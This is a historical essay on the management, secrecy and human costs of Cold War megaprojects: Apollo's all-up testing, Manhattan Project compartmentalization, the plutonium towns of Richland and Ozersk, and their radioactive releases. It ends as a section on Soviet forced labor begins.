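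George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, decided to test the Saturn rockets "all-up", with every stage live from the start. He came from Space Technology Laboratories, the successor to Ramo-Wooldridge's missile division, which had begun testing Atlas with little more than an airframe, engines and an autopilot, then added other subsystems one at a time. NASA had planned to build up the Saturn rockets in a similar way. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, the agency announced the change to all-up testing on October 30, 1963.

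This sounded reckless to the engineers under Wernher von Braun, who were developing the rocket. If the first stage failed, they would lose working upper stages too. Von Braun explains why they gave in in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*. A rocket with water ballast in place of its upper stages would be much shorter than the real one, so it would behave differently in flight. They could make it the right size by filling the dummy tanks with liquid hydrogen, but then they might as well burn the hydrogen and test the engines too. Von Braun later thought that a landing as early as 1969 would have been impossible without Mueller's decision, because the old plan called for at least ten Saturn V flights before one carried a crew. Apollo 8 took three men to the Moon after two flights of the rocket.

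Mueller recalled in Air & Space's *A&S Interview* that von Braun's people appealed over his head to Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator. Seamans listened and sent them back to Mueller. This is probably the clearest case of central command in Apollo, with headquarters overruling its most experienced rocket builders on a technical question.

Headquarters sometimes had to compromise. When defects appeared in North American Aviation's second stage, von Braun's engineers began taking apart every stage the company delivered, which nearly stopped production. NASA's administrator, James Webb, told them to stop and said, "We've got to trust American industry." At the meeting to settle the dispute, one of the engineers produced a rag that they had found inside the hardware. The two sides agreed that NASA would spend 10% of its funding on keeping enough expertise in-house to check its contractors.

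### Command or negotiation

Ramo-Wooldridge had the legal authority to order contractors to change their designs, but its engineers preferred meetings and visits and used formal directives only as a last resort. This was quick, but they did the paperwork afterward, if at all, and many changes never entered a contract. When the Air Force later negotiated prices, it found that what the contractors were building often differed from the official record, and costs climbed. An investigating committee reported in 1956 that almost everyone had been "more interested in getting his work done fast than in observing regulations". Orders pass down unchanged in Mumford's account, whereas these engineers settled many of them in conversation.

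Some engineers also thought that a strict chain of command worked badly for this kind of job. Johnson quotes H. F. Lanier of Goodyear Aircraft, who warned in 1956 that an organization with rigidly controlled assignments is soon limited to the ideas of the few people at the top. Lanier described companies experimenting with a "matrix", in which an engineer answers both to the head of a specialty, such as electronics, and to the manager of a project. This became standard in aerospace by the 1960s. An engineer with two bosses has to help them resolve their disagreements, which fits poorly with the idea of people as parts of a machine.

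The methods came out of rivalry between the groups involved. Lichtgarn's review of *The Secret of Apollo* quotes Johnson, the book's author, as arguing that each group promoted the parts of systems management that suited it and fought the rest. Lenfle and Loch (2010) argue in *Lost Roots* that the projects of the 1940s and 1950s succeeded through parallel trials and trial and error, and that project management became preoccupied with control only in the 1960s, under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. If they are right, project management resembled Mumford's megamachine more in the 1960s than during its early successes.

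The historian Thomas Hughes gave the managers considerable credit. In *Rescuing Prometheus* (1998), he treated Atlas as one of several projects, along with the computer network ARPANET, in which people learned to build large systems from untested technology and organizations with conflicting aims. This seems a fair description of what Schriever and Phillips achieved. They had power over the schedule, the budget and the points where one company's work met another's. Within those limits, firms kept their own managers and methods and could fight decisions they disliked, as Convair did for months. By Mumford's test of central command, Atlas and Apollo both look like negotiated coordination under a strong central office, though Apollo was more centralized.

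That judgment fits the technicians less well than the firms, managers and engineers, who could take a proposed change to the board. Before configuration control, a technician on the launch pad who saw something wrong could fix it on the spot. Afterward, he had to wait for the board to approve the change. The rule made the missiles safer to fire, but it also made his job more like the one Mumford described.

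## Secrecy and the division of knowledge

Many of the Manhattan Project's workers learned what they had been working on only from radio reports about Hiroshima, according to the Department of Energy. They had not known because of compartmentalization, the rule that each worker is told only what their task requires. General Groves called this rule "the very heart of security".

Civilian scientists began restricting information about uranium research before the Army did. In 1939, refugee physicists tried to persuade their American colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission, and in 1940 a scientific committee got most of them to agree. The civilian agency that took over the uranium work that June required clearances and compartmentalization, but it applied compartmentalization mainly to research. The Army extended it to almost everything the project did, according to the National Counterintelligence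 Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

### How the rule worked

A new employee first needed a clearance. Investigators looked hardest at people whose records were thin or suspicious, and at scientists who had recently come from countries under Axis control. But Groves weighed the risk against what a person could contribute. Oppenheimer had given money to causes the Communist Party supported, and his wife and brother had been members. Groves later testified that his security officers had reported that they "could not and would not clear him" (Atomic Archive, *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Groves overruled them in July 1943 because he thought the project could not do without Oppenheimer.

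People with a clearance could have only the information their jobs required. The District told supervisors to divide people into small teams and keep each team from inspecting or discussing another's work. *Secrets*, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein's review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, describes how the color of a badge at Los Alamos showed how much its wearer could know. Scientists wore white. Technicians and secretaries wore red and might know a great deal about their own jobs, but nothing beyond them. Clerks wore blue and could see schedules and names. Guards with yellow badges could enter the technical area but could not learn anything classified.

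The District treated its purchases in much the same way. It split up blueprints so that nobody could work out a whole plant from one set, and it had manufacturers make and assemble equipment in different places. Plant managers spread their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at the electromagnetic plant received a plausible but false explanation of their work. In code, plutonium was "94", Los Alamos was "Site Y", and Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Chicago laboratory, was "A. H. Comas".

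Scientists needed Groves's permission to travel between sites. In June 1943, he, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what information Chicago and Los Alamos could share. Only named people could exchange information, and it had to benefit the work at both sites. They could not discuss production reactors, weapons or schedules. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person.

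The government also tried to keep the subject out of the news. On June 28, 1943, the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of other elements. Compliance was voluntary, and Groves had worried that the request would do more harm than good. His staff eventually checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. They let papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print some local news, because complete silence about thousands of newcomers would have attracted more attention.

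Project workers saw warnings against loose talk in training films, on telephone stickers and in their pay envelopes. Since the security staff could not explain what the secret was, they appealed to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. Los Alamos had stricter rules. Censors read the mail, and employees could travel no more than 100 miles, and only once a month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Counterintelligence officers eavesdropped on conversations in Santa Fe bars. The physicist Robert Serber tried to spread false rumors about the laboratory in local saloons, but had trouble getting anyone to listen.

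### The exception at Los Alamos

In May 1943, the physicist Hans Bethe proposed a regular colloquium where the Los Alamos staff could hear about each other's work. According to Thorpe and Shapin (2000), in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, Oppenheimer used the first meeting to review the whole program, and Groves told him he found this disturbing. They compromised by admitting only people with a science degree, which kept out most of the technicians and most of the drafted men in the Special Engineer Detachment. Each member also needed someone to vouch for him, and speakers could say only a limited amount about other sites.

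Groves could accept this because Los Alamos was isolated. It became one large compartment, where people could talk fairly freely but could not send information out without his approval. The arrangement was an exception to his rule, but a narrower one than some of the physicists remembered.

The physicist Victor Weisskopf thought that each scientist had to "know the whole thing if he was to be creative", and he credited Oppenheimer with insisting on it. David Hawkins, a philosopher who worked as an administrator at the laboratory, thought the colloquium did less to spread information than to create a sense of common effort, and Groves came to agree. If so, the meetings may have helped people work hard without much affecting the design. By November 1943, Oppenheimer was already worried about communication between the laboratory's divisions. The laboratory had become complicated enough to separate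 people even without security restrictions.

Scientists complained that compartmentalization slowed their work. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He said that because the relevant facts were in different compartments, scientists had failed to realize they could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb. No one can verify his estimate of eighteen months. Even if Szilard was right, the mistake happened before the Army took over the project, so the civilian scientists' version of the rule was to blame. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining that the policy was like working with "three hands tied behind your back". British scientists thought Groves's rules made efficient work impossible, and noticed that the Americans also used them as a convenient excuse to withhold information from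 their allies.

Groves believed the opposite, arguing that compartmentalization made people more efficient because they had to "stick to their knitting" and could not use the project to satisfy their curiosity. The historian Stanley Goldberg described the system as putting each task in "a cubicle isolated from all the other cubicles". In *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995), he argued that Groves understood the scientists' work was crucial but saw it as only one of many parts of the project.

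A pipe fitter at Hanford could do excellent work without having heard of plutonium, and most of the workforce had jobs more like his than like Szilard's. In research, though, a need-to-know rule only works well if someone can tell in advance which facts will matter. Groves couldn't know that, and often the scientists couldn't either. The physicist James Franck conceded in September 1945 that the officers had been right to be strict, but he thought the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

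### What Congress knew

In December 1942, Vannevar Bush advised Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the project's budget before an appropriations committee. For this reason, the project at first used Roosevelt's discretionary funds. Later money came from a general Army engineering budget, which legislators voted for without knowing that it included money for a bomb.

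Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, led a committee investigating waste in war production when he noticed a large plant near Pasco, Washington, known as Hanford. On June 17, 1943, Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned him and asked him to drop the inquiry, according to HISTORY.com's *FDR's secretary of war stifles Truman's inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (2009). Later that year, a Washington Post columnist reported that Truman's committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in the state. The Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn before it spread widely.

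By early 1944, the project had already outspent Bush's original estimate and needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, too much to hide without help. On February 18, Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, briefed three leaders of the House. The leaders promised their support and agreed to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose. Four senators heard a similar briefing in June, so seven of the 531 members of Congress had now officially heard about the bomb.

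Albert Engel, a Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to put off. War Department officials had talked him out of visiting Oak Ridge in late 1943. In February 1945 he told them he had heard rumors of waste and would not approve the next year's money without more information. Stimson and another congressman persuaded him not to object on the House floor, but they had to promise him a visit. In May, Groves gave Engel and four colleagues a two-day tour of Oak Ridge. They came back satisfied that the government had spent the money well.

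The Department of Energy's history calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it allowed the project's leaders to make decisions with little regard for normal politics. Wellerstein thinks this freedom was the problem, because secrecy also hid the rising costs and the shift from deterring a German bomb to using an American one on Japan. Congress might well have paid for everything if it had known, since all seven congressional leaders briefed in 1944 were enthusiastic. But they heard about the bomb from the people asking for the money and had no way of getting a second opinion. Engel's visit had the same weakness, since Groves was his guide.

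This exclusion of Congress fits Mumford's account better than most of what the project did. Other war agencies could delay Groves's orders for steel or electricians, but for most of the war Congress could not discuss whether he should get them.

### Leaks and spies

The project's security staff investigated more than 1,500 leaks of classified information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. They also handled about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk, and the usual punishment was a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. In one group of cases, Protestant ministers in the South had preached about the enormous energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

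Fifteen hundred leak cases is not many for a project that made about half a million hires, roughly three for every thousand. But the total includes only leaks that somebody noticed, so it may miss those by competent spies.

The project caught some people who were helping the Soviet Union. In 1943, agents identified employees at the Berkeley laboratory who were passing information to Communist Party members, who took it to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could and assigned them to jobs where it could watch them. In April 1944, the FBI found a similar operation at the Chicago laboratory.

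Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security force didn't catch a single spy at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had come with the British team, gave the Soviet Union much of what he knew about the bomb. British authorities arrested him in early 1950, several months after the first Soviet test. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant at the laboratory, also passed on information.

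Compartmentalization is supposed to limit the damage any one spy can do, and it probably did at the big plants. It could do much less at Los Alamos, where physicists had to understand how the parts of a bomb fitted together. This supports Groves's suspicion of the colloquium, though not very strongly, because Fuchs learned a lot through his own work and Greenglass was the kind of technical worker the colloquium excluded.

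Germany and Japan never learned much about the bomb, but the rule may not be the reason. Wellerstein argues that their intelligence services could barely operate in the United States and missed several prominent leaks. Stalin learned of the bomb despite the system, which kept it secret from most of Congress and most of the people building it.

### Restricted data

Groves commissioned the first official account of the project, which the physicist Henry Smyth wrote and the government published a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Smyth explained at length how hard it was to produce plutonium but left out implosion, the method of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives. The report let the Army justify its spending while choosing which details to make public.

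Congress made the system permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called "restricted data". It covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing their materials, or using those materials for power. Such information was secret from the start, without the usual decision by an official to classify it, unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that it was safe to publish. This applied even to ideas that private citizens had without government help.

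The physicist Keith Brueckner ran into this rule in 1969 while working with a private company on using lasers to produce fusion energy. When he applied for three patents, he learned that his own ideas were classified. Scientists in the hydrogen bomb program had already had similar ones. The Commission had also been strict in 1950, when Bethe wrote about the hydrogen bomb for *Scientific American*. Bernstein, who knew Bethe well, writes that he was scrupulous about leaving out restricted data. The Commission still made the magazine destroy several thousand copies, on the grounds that it was revealing for someone like Bethe to write on the subject at all.

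Some of this secrecy protected very little. The United States kept its research on controlled fusion classified until 1958, when American and Soviet scientists presented their results at a conference in Geneva. Bernstein recalls that the Russians had more to teach the Americans than the other way around.

The Act also set up a congressional committee to oversee the Commission, so some legislators now had a legal right to know. But when members asked how many nuclear weapons the country had, Marshall, by then secretary of defense, refused to tell them, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books.

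Medical experiments are the clearest case of secrecy hiding harm. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the Commission injected plutonium into eighteen hospital patients, apparently without telling most of them what it was. The doctors wanted to find out how quickly the body excretes plutonium so that they could set safety limits for workers. In April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Commission gave instructions to withhold any document on human experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

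Declassification officers at first interpreted this rule so broadly that they also withheld records of routine medical checks and accidents. The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* describes how another colonel narrowed it to experiments in which someone had deliberately put material into a person's body. The plutonium injections stayed secret under the narrower rule. The report on them became the basis for widely used safety procedures, but the public could not see it until 1971. In the same month as Haywood's memo, the Commission's general manager had written that research on people should offer them some prospect of medical benefit, which the injections did not offer.

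Haywood's worries about lawsuits and public opinion had nothing to do with helping an enemy build a bomb. Kaplan (2023), in *A New Chilling Secret About the Manhattan Project*, reports that Groves also misled Congress and the public about radiation sickness, at first out of ignorance and later on purpose. This supports Mumford's claim about a monopoly of knowledge, since secrecy protected the people responsible from criticism for over twenty years.

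### Who knew the whole

Mumford's modern priests were scientists, but the nearest thing to a high priest in the Manhattan Project was Groves, an Army engineer. Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer, who seems the more obvious candidate, understood everything that went on at Los Alamos, from theoretical physics to the machine shop, but Los Alamos was only one site. *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995), a profile of Goldberg and his research, reports that only Groves and his secretary knew the project's full scope. It adds that even the president was kept in the dark, which can't be quite right about Roosevelt, who had approved the program, but others certainly knew much less than Groves did.

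Scientists had some influence over policy. Bush and two other scientific administrators sat on the Interim Committee, which Stimson set up in May 1945 to advise on the bomb, and Oppenheimer and three other physicists advised the committee. They had this influence because Stimson invited them. The four physicists told the committee that they had no special competence in political or military questions. Scientists at Chicago who knew much of the same physics wanted a wider discussion before the bomb was used, but failed to get one.

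President Truman knew little about the project. He had his first full briefing on April 25, 1945, nearly two weeks after taking office. Groves brought a 23-page memorandum, but Truman kept interrupting and complained that he didn't like to read papers. The meeting lasted at most 45 minutes, and Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much in that time. Three months later, Truman wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein believes Truman meant this and had misunderstood the plan, although he acknowledges that most scholars disagree.

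If he is right, knowledge gave Groves a good deal of power, because the man with the authority to stop him didn't fully understand what he was doing. But that power had limits. Groves wanted Kyoto to be the first target, but Stimson, a lawyer by training, took the city off the list and Truman backed him. On August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported in a memo that another bomb would soon be ready. Marshall wrote on the memo that no one was to use it on Japan without the president's express authority.

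## The plutonium cities of Richland and Ozersk

The United States and the Soviet Union both made plutonium for bombs at remote plants, and each plant needed a town for its workers. Hanford's operators lived in Richland, Washington. The staff of Mayak, a secret plant that started up in the southern Urals in the late 1940s, lived in Ozersk, a closed city with controlled entry and residence. Both plants contaminated their surroundings for about four decades, yet hardly any of their workers complained in public. In *Plutopia* (2013), Kate Brown attributes this silence partly to guards and fences, but also in large part to good houses, good schools and high wages.

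### From camps to family towns

The people who built the plants lived elsewhere. According to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*, nearly 50,000 of them stayed in a construction camp at Hanford, mostly in barracks segregated by sex and race. Soldiers and prisoners built Mayak. In the History News Network interview *Kate Brown*, Brown describes the camps at both sites as places where single men drank, fought and walked off the job without warning. Some prisoners stayed in Ozersk after their release, and Coumel's *La fabrique de l’arme nucléaire dans la guerre froide* (2026) links the town's high crime to their presence.

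In Brown's account, managers wanted steadier people to run the plants. They thought workers with families would go home at night and turn up for the morning shift. There were other reasons to separate the operators from the builders. Scientists had warned that permanent staff could not safely live within ten miles of the plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Richland Town Site*. Planners also considered it a security risk to let the two groups mix, because the operators knew details that the builders did not.

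General Groves wanted plain, cheap housing. According to Thompson in *Richland's Alphabet Houses*, a DuPont vice president argued with Groves about it for more than a year, because the company thought skilled staff would not stay without decent homes. Turnover at the construction camp helped DuPont's case. Groves later admitted that his concern with morale was "not entirely altruistic", since clerks could easily find jobs in Yakima or Seattle.

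DuPont's architect had ninety days to lay out Richland and draw 22 house plans. By early 1945 the town had about 4,300 homes, 1,800 of them prefabricated. Supervisors could rent detached houses, while operators and foremen got duplexes and prefabs. Rents ran from $33 to $70 a month. Coal, water and electricity were free, and the company replaced light bulbs.

General Electric took over from DuPont in 1946. Time's 1958 report *Goodbye to All That* said that Richland had no slums, no unemployment and no taxes, and that the company paid municipal employees 30% to 40% more than neighboring towns did. Unemployment was bound to be low, because the town admitted only people with jobs there. Loeb's *Nuclear Culture* adds that the jail held no prisoners from 1945 to 1947. Brown says that in the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission spent more each year on Richland's schools than on managing Hanford's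 radioactive waste.

Ozersk offered a Soviet version of the same life. Stalin assured Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the bomb project, that even a poor country could let a few people live well, with their own dachas and cars. Brown told the Carnegie Council that Ozersk's workers earned about 30% more than others in the area, and that its shops were supplied as well as the leadership in Moscow. Coumel quotes a speaker at a municipal meeting in the early 1960s saying that the city was on no map but many people envied its living conditions.

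### Who could not live there

Janitors and laborers could not live in Richland. *Growing Up in Richland*, by Harrington, Helfenstein and Ross, says that only white-collar staff could live there. That seems wrong, since the town had homes for operators and foremen, and Brown describes most of the plant's employees as blue-collar workers.

Richland also excluded people by race. *African Americans and the Manhattan Project, Richland, WA (1942-1945)* (Newman, 2017) reports that about 15,000 Black workers came to build Hanford under a federal rule that kept their share of the construction force between 10% and 20%. Many lost their jobs when the war ended, and the authorities expected them to return to their hometowns, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *After the War*. Brown says that no Black or Mexican American people lived in Richland until 1951. Former residents whose memories Tougaloo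 College has collected also recall an all-white town. Black workers who stayed in the area mostly had to live in Pasco, a few miles away, in conditions Coumel calls squalid.

At Mayak, the authorities considered the local Bashkirs and Tatars, who were mostly Muslim, a security threat and did not hire them. Both plants gave much of the dirtiest work to temporary laborers and soldiers, and Mayak also used prisoners. Brown says nobody monitored the temporary workers' radiation doses. When they moved on, they took with them any radioactive material they had swallowed or inhaled, and their later illnesses did not appear in the plants' records.

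### What the residents agreed to

Brown argues that "residents gave up their civil and biological rights for consumer rights." She uses "biological rights" to mean the right to live in a place and consume products that are free of toxins. Residents of both cities also lost civil rights. Richland had no elections and no privately owned homes, and the company chose the shopkeepers. Ozersk had no local Communist Party organization, so its residents lacked even the usual Soviet form of political participation.

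The arrangement looks a lot like Mumford's "magnificent bribe", except that people who took the bribe were supposed to ask for nothing more. Richland's residents kept bargaining, though mostly for more of what they already had. They argued that they were risking their lives for the country, and won rent subsidies, larger school budgets and tax breaks. Brown also says residents knew they could lose their place in town for questioning their superiors. That threat would have discouraged complaints about safety more than requests for a new school.

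Richland's residents also voted on self-government. They rejected it by three to one in 1955, then approved it in July 1958 by about four to one (2,932 votes to 724, according to HistoryLink). By then a federal law required the government to hand over the town within five years, and families were already buying their houses, so the second vote was partly about how to manage a change that was coming anyway. But when the first mayor, Pat Mettil, said that American citizens "had a right to make their own mistakes", she did not sound like someone who had traded away her political rights.

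The Wilson Center's *Plutopia* reports that Ozersk residents voted after the Soviet collapse to keep their fences and guards. This is probably the best evidence of consent in either town. The Soviet government had admitted in 1989 to a major accident at Mayak, so the voters knew more than earlier residents had. They also knew what life was like in nearby cities, and a fence may have looked attractive while the Russian economy was collapsing. But villagers downstream had no say in the original bargain and got none of its benefits.

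In *Plutonium Towns in the Cold War*, Hamblin (2014) finds Brown unclear about whether residents gambled with their health or their governments deceived them. Both seem to have happened. Medical staff told residents that they were healthier than the national average, but the towns were full of young, well-fed families with their own doctors, so the comparison was weak evidence about the effects of radiation. People who accepted the risk on that basis did not know what they were accepting. Hamblin also notes that many of them later treated whistleblowers as traitors, so some of the ignorance was willful.

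Coumel questions the pairing itself. He is puzzled by Brown's parallel between Black workers at Hanford and Gulag prisoners, and finds no proof for her claim that the Soviet secret police took its methods from the FBI. The evidence is also lopsided, since only two of the roughly twenty archives and document centers she used were in Russia. In Five Books, however, the historian J. R. McNeill says the structure works very well and also deals with the differences.

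Brown's comparison is most convincing on why people wanted to stay, and weaker on what would have happened if they had wanted to leave. Richland had fewer fences than Los Alamos or Oak Ridge, and the Department of Energy's history compares it to a typical company town. A family tired of General Electric could move to Pasco or Kennewick and buy a house, as a growing number did in the 1950s.

### Green fuel

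Uranium fuel fresh from a reactor is full of short-lived radioactive isotopes, including iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid. Plants were supposed to leave the fuel in water for about ninety days before dissolving it to extract the plutonium. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so after ninety days only about one part in 2,400 remains. After sixteen days a quarter remains, about 600 times as much. Engineers called fuel that had not cooled long enough "green".

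Early in 1945, Hanford was behind schedule, and Army officials pressed DuPont to process green fuel against its managers' better judgment. According to Brown, this continued until January 1946, months after Japan's surrender, because nobody had ordered a stop. She told History News Network that the practice added tens of thousands of curies to the environment (a curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second). The federal Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project gave a much higher estimate, concluding that the plant released about 740,000 curies of iodine-131 into the air between 1944 and 1972, most of it by the end of 1947.

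In December 1949 Hanford processed green fuel again, this time to test how well instruments could trace the isotopes as they spread across eastern Washington. The experiment, known as the Green Run, released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131. It is notorious because it was deliberate, but it accounted for only about 1% of the iodine in the official total, and ordinary production did far more of the damage.

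### The Techa River and the 1957 explosion

Mayak processed green fuel for years. When it ran out of tanks for its most radioactive waste, its managers decided to pour the waste into the Techa River rather than stop production. Brown (2022), in *Plutonium's Fatal Attraction*, puts the discharge at 4,300 curies a day and 3.2 million curies in total between 1949 and 1951. These figures are consistent, since reaching the total at that rate would take about two years.

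The Techa is slow and marshy, so much of the waste settled near the villages. People drank the water, bathed in it and gave it to their livestock, because nobody had told them about the dumping. When Soviet doctors examined the villages in 1951, they found contamination on almost every object and person. The Army moved some villagers away over the next ten years but left many behind. Doctors described a pattern of fatigue, aches and anemia, which they eventually called chronic radiation syndrome. Officials instead blamed alcohol, inbreeding or fear of radiation.

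On September 29, 1957, an underground waste tank exploded at Mayak. Brown writes that 20 million curies of fallout spread over an area four miles wide and thirty miles long. Soviet estimates also put the release at 20 million curies, but according to them about nine-tenths of it landed close by and some 2 million curies drifted over the countryside. Soldiers evacuated seven of the 87 contaminated villages downwind, and 23 more in 1960.

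Hamblin objects to Brown's description of the accident in *Plutopia* as "a megaton nuclear explosion", which would have been some fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The usual explanation is that the tank's cooling failed and its dried-out salts exploded chemically, with the force of perhaps 100 tons of TNT, or one ten-thousandth of a megaton. As Hamblin says, the claim adds nothing to Brown's argument, because a chemical explosion can spread radioactive waste just as well.

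He finds her account of the cleanup much stronger. Soldiers and prisoners did most of it, which allowed Mayak to claim a good safety record for its own employees. Brown estimates that between 7,500 and 25,000 people took part, and says the fate of 92% of them is unknown.

### Two hundred million curies

Brown's best-known statistic is that each plant released 200 million curies, twice as much as the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. She told History News Network that this was "just a guess". The introduction to that interview misprints the figure as 200 curies, while Physics World's *Personal reflections on Plutopia* correctly gives at least 200 million. Brown told the Carnegie Council that each plant released 350 million curies. She had given History News Network that number for the waste still in Hanford's tanks, so she may have confused the two.

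The releases that left the Hanford site do not easily add up to 200 million curies. Brown says that between 7,000 and 14,000 curies a day went into the Columbia River at the peak of production in the 1950s. Even at the higher rate, reaching 200 million would take 39 years, and the peak was much shorter. The iodine in the official reconstruction adds less than a million. The total probably includes the liquid waste that engineers poured into trenches and wells on the site. Similarly, at Mayak, the official estimate for Lake Karachay, where the plant began dumping waste in 1951, is about 120 million curies. That waste was in the open, and some of it blew away in a drought in 1967, but most of it never reached the surrounding population.

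The comparison with Chernobyl is also shaky. Brown put that accident at 50 to 100 million curies, close to the Soviet Union's 1986 figure. Later international estimates are around 380 million, about half of it inert gases that quickly disperse. By those estimates, her guess for each plant is about half of Chernobyl's total, or roughly equal to that total excluding the gases. A total in curies is a poor guide to harm because it counts an isotope that decays within hours the same as one that stays in bone for decades.

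### What the health studies found

Three large studies of the people exposed have mainly tested whether disease becomes more common as the dose rises.

| | Mayak workers | Techa villagers | Hanford thyroid study |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 26,000, hired 1948–82 | Nearly 30,000, born before 1950 and living by the river in the 1950s | 3,440, born 1940–46 in counties around Hanford |
| Follow-up | Deaths to 2008 | Deaths to 2007 | Medical examinations, 1992–97 |
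| Finding | Lung, liver and bone cancer rise with plutonium dose | About 50 of 2,303 deaths from solid cancers attributable to radiation | Thyroid disease no more common at higher doses |
| Main limit | No plutonium measurements for many workers | Doses reconstructed long afterward | Doses depend partly on how much milk families remembered children drinking |

The Mayak results are the clearest. Besides the cancers linked to plutonium, deaths from other solid cancers (tumors, not blood cancers) rose by roughly 16% for each gray of external radiation. A gray is a unit of absorbed dose. One gray is a large dose for a worker, and many of Mayak's early employees received that much or more.

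The Techa estimate of about 50 deaths is 2% of the solid cancer deaths in the study. Leukemia, which the estimate leaves out, also increased with dose. Brown told the Carnegie Council that 97% of people in the riverside communities have some chronic health problem. That may be true, but it is weak evidence about the effects of radiation without the rate in similar villages on a clean river.

The Hanford study makes a very large effect on thyroid disease around Hanford unlikely, but it does not show that the iodine was harmless. Iodine-131 is a real danger to children, since doctors found many more thyroid cancers among those exposed to it from Chernobyl. Errors in estimating each child's dose tend to hide a small effect, and the Hanford families had to recall what their children ate and drank some fifty years earlier. The study also covered no diseases other than thyroid disease.

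None of these studies provides much information about the temporary workers. Brown estimates that 90% of those who worked at the Mayak site, including itinerant laborers, prisoners and soldiers, were never medically monitored. Some of them probably received the highest doses, so the results for regular employees may understate the harm Mayak did to its workforce.

### Keeping the reactors running

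Richland's residents had good reason to fear the end of plutonium production, since the town had almost no other industry. When the Atomic Energy Commission cut production in 1964, it set up an Office of Economic Impact and Conversion, and its report for that year covers efforts to diversify Hanford's economy. According to Brown, city leaders campaigned to keep the plants open even though the government had enough plutonium. By the 1980s the country had made 50% more plutonium than it had put into deployed warheads.

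John Findlay and Bruce Hevly, who wrote a separate history of Hanford, also found an active local lobby. In History News Network's *Western Trailblazers of the Atomic Age and Beyond*, Findlay says the towns around Hanford sometimes resisted what the federal government wanted and sometimes pushed it further. Hevly rejects the idea that Washington State was simply a victim of federal secrecy. "We wanted the government here," he says, because people all over the state wanted jobs and industry. He accepts that officials often withheld the facts, but he thinks residents knew enough about Hanford to share some responsibility for it.

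The lobby remained active after Chernobyl. In November 1986, about 2,000 people joined hands across the Columbia to support plutonium processing and other nuclear projects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). Scientists and local business people organized the rally, and speakers warned about lost jobs. Two of Hanford's processing plants had recently shut because of safety problems. When the federal government announced the closure of N Reactor, which made both plutonium and electricity, a memorial in the Washington State Legislature warned President Reagan that the state would lose between 6,000 and 12,000 skilled jobs.

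This is good evidence of self-expansion, but for a time the local lobby wanted the same thing as Washington, because the Reagan administration was trying to build more nuclear weapons in the 1980s. The lobby eventually lost, and by the end of the decade N Reactor had closed and Hanford had stopped making plutonium.

Cleanup then became the main business. Hamblin notes that some residents were delighted to find that it could bring in federal money too. Hanford has 177 underground tanks, which held about 56 million gallons of waste. Brown counted at least 69 that had leaked, losing more than a million gallons to the soil. In October 2025, the Department of Energy began turning some of the less radioactive tank waste into glass. As of 2026, a separate plant for the most radioactive waste is not due to start until the 2030s.

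Mayak still reprocesses nuclear fuel. Workers have filled in Lake Karachay, but the radioactive material remains in the ground beneath it. Ozersk is still a closed city, and Coumel writes that neither foreign nor Russian researchers can get in.

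## Forced labor and imprisoned scientists in the Soviet programs

The Gulag, the Soviet system of labor camps, supplied the prisoners who built Mayak, as well as workers for uranium mines and other secret cities. Some arrested scientists and engineers were sent to sharashkas, prison laboratories and design bureaus where they did technical work under guard. Sergei Korolev, whose R-7 rocket launched Sputnik, spent almost four years in them. Mumford considered Stalin's Soviet Union a throwback to the ancient megamachine, and the camps seem to resemble it closely. The sharashkas resemble it less, because the state needed particular people and sometimes had to search the camps for them.

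### Beria's committee

Stalin created a Special Committee for the atomic project on August 20, 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, and put Lavrenty Beria in charge. Most of its members were politicians and managers, but it included two physicists, Igor Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. Boris Vannikov headed the agency that carried out the committee's decisions. He had run the munitions industry and spent several weeks in prison in 1941.

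According to CIA's *Cold War Atomic Intel*, the security services had a large role because the project was a high priority and needed absolute secrecy, because managers with a police background could get things done, and because the services had money, materials and prisoners.

Final decisions still went to Stalin. In *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, the biologist and historian Zhores Medvedev explains that officials sought Stalin's signature even on seemingly trivial matters because it guaranteed other ministries' support. General Groves also had a president's order, but in 1944 the War Department was still reminding other agencies of it. Because an official who ignored Stalin's signature could expect to be shot, it probably secured cooperation faster than the president's order did.

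### Who dug the uranium

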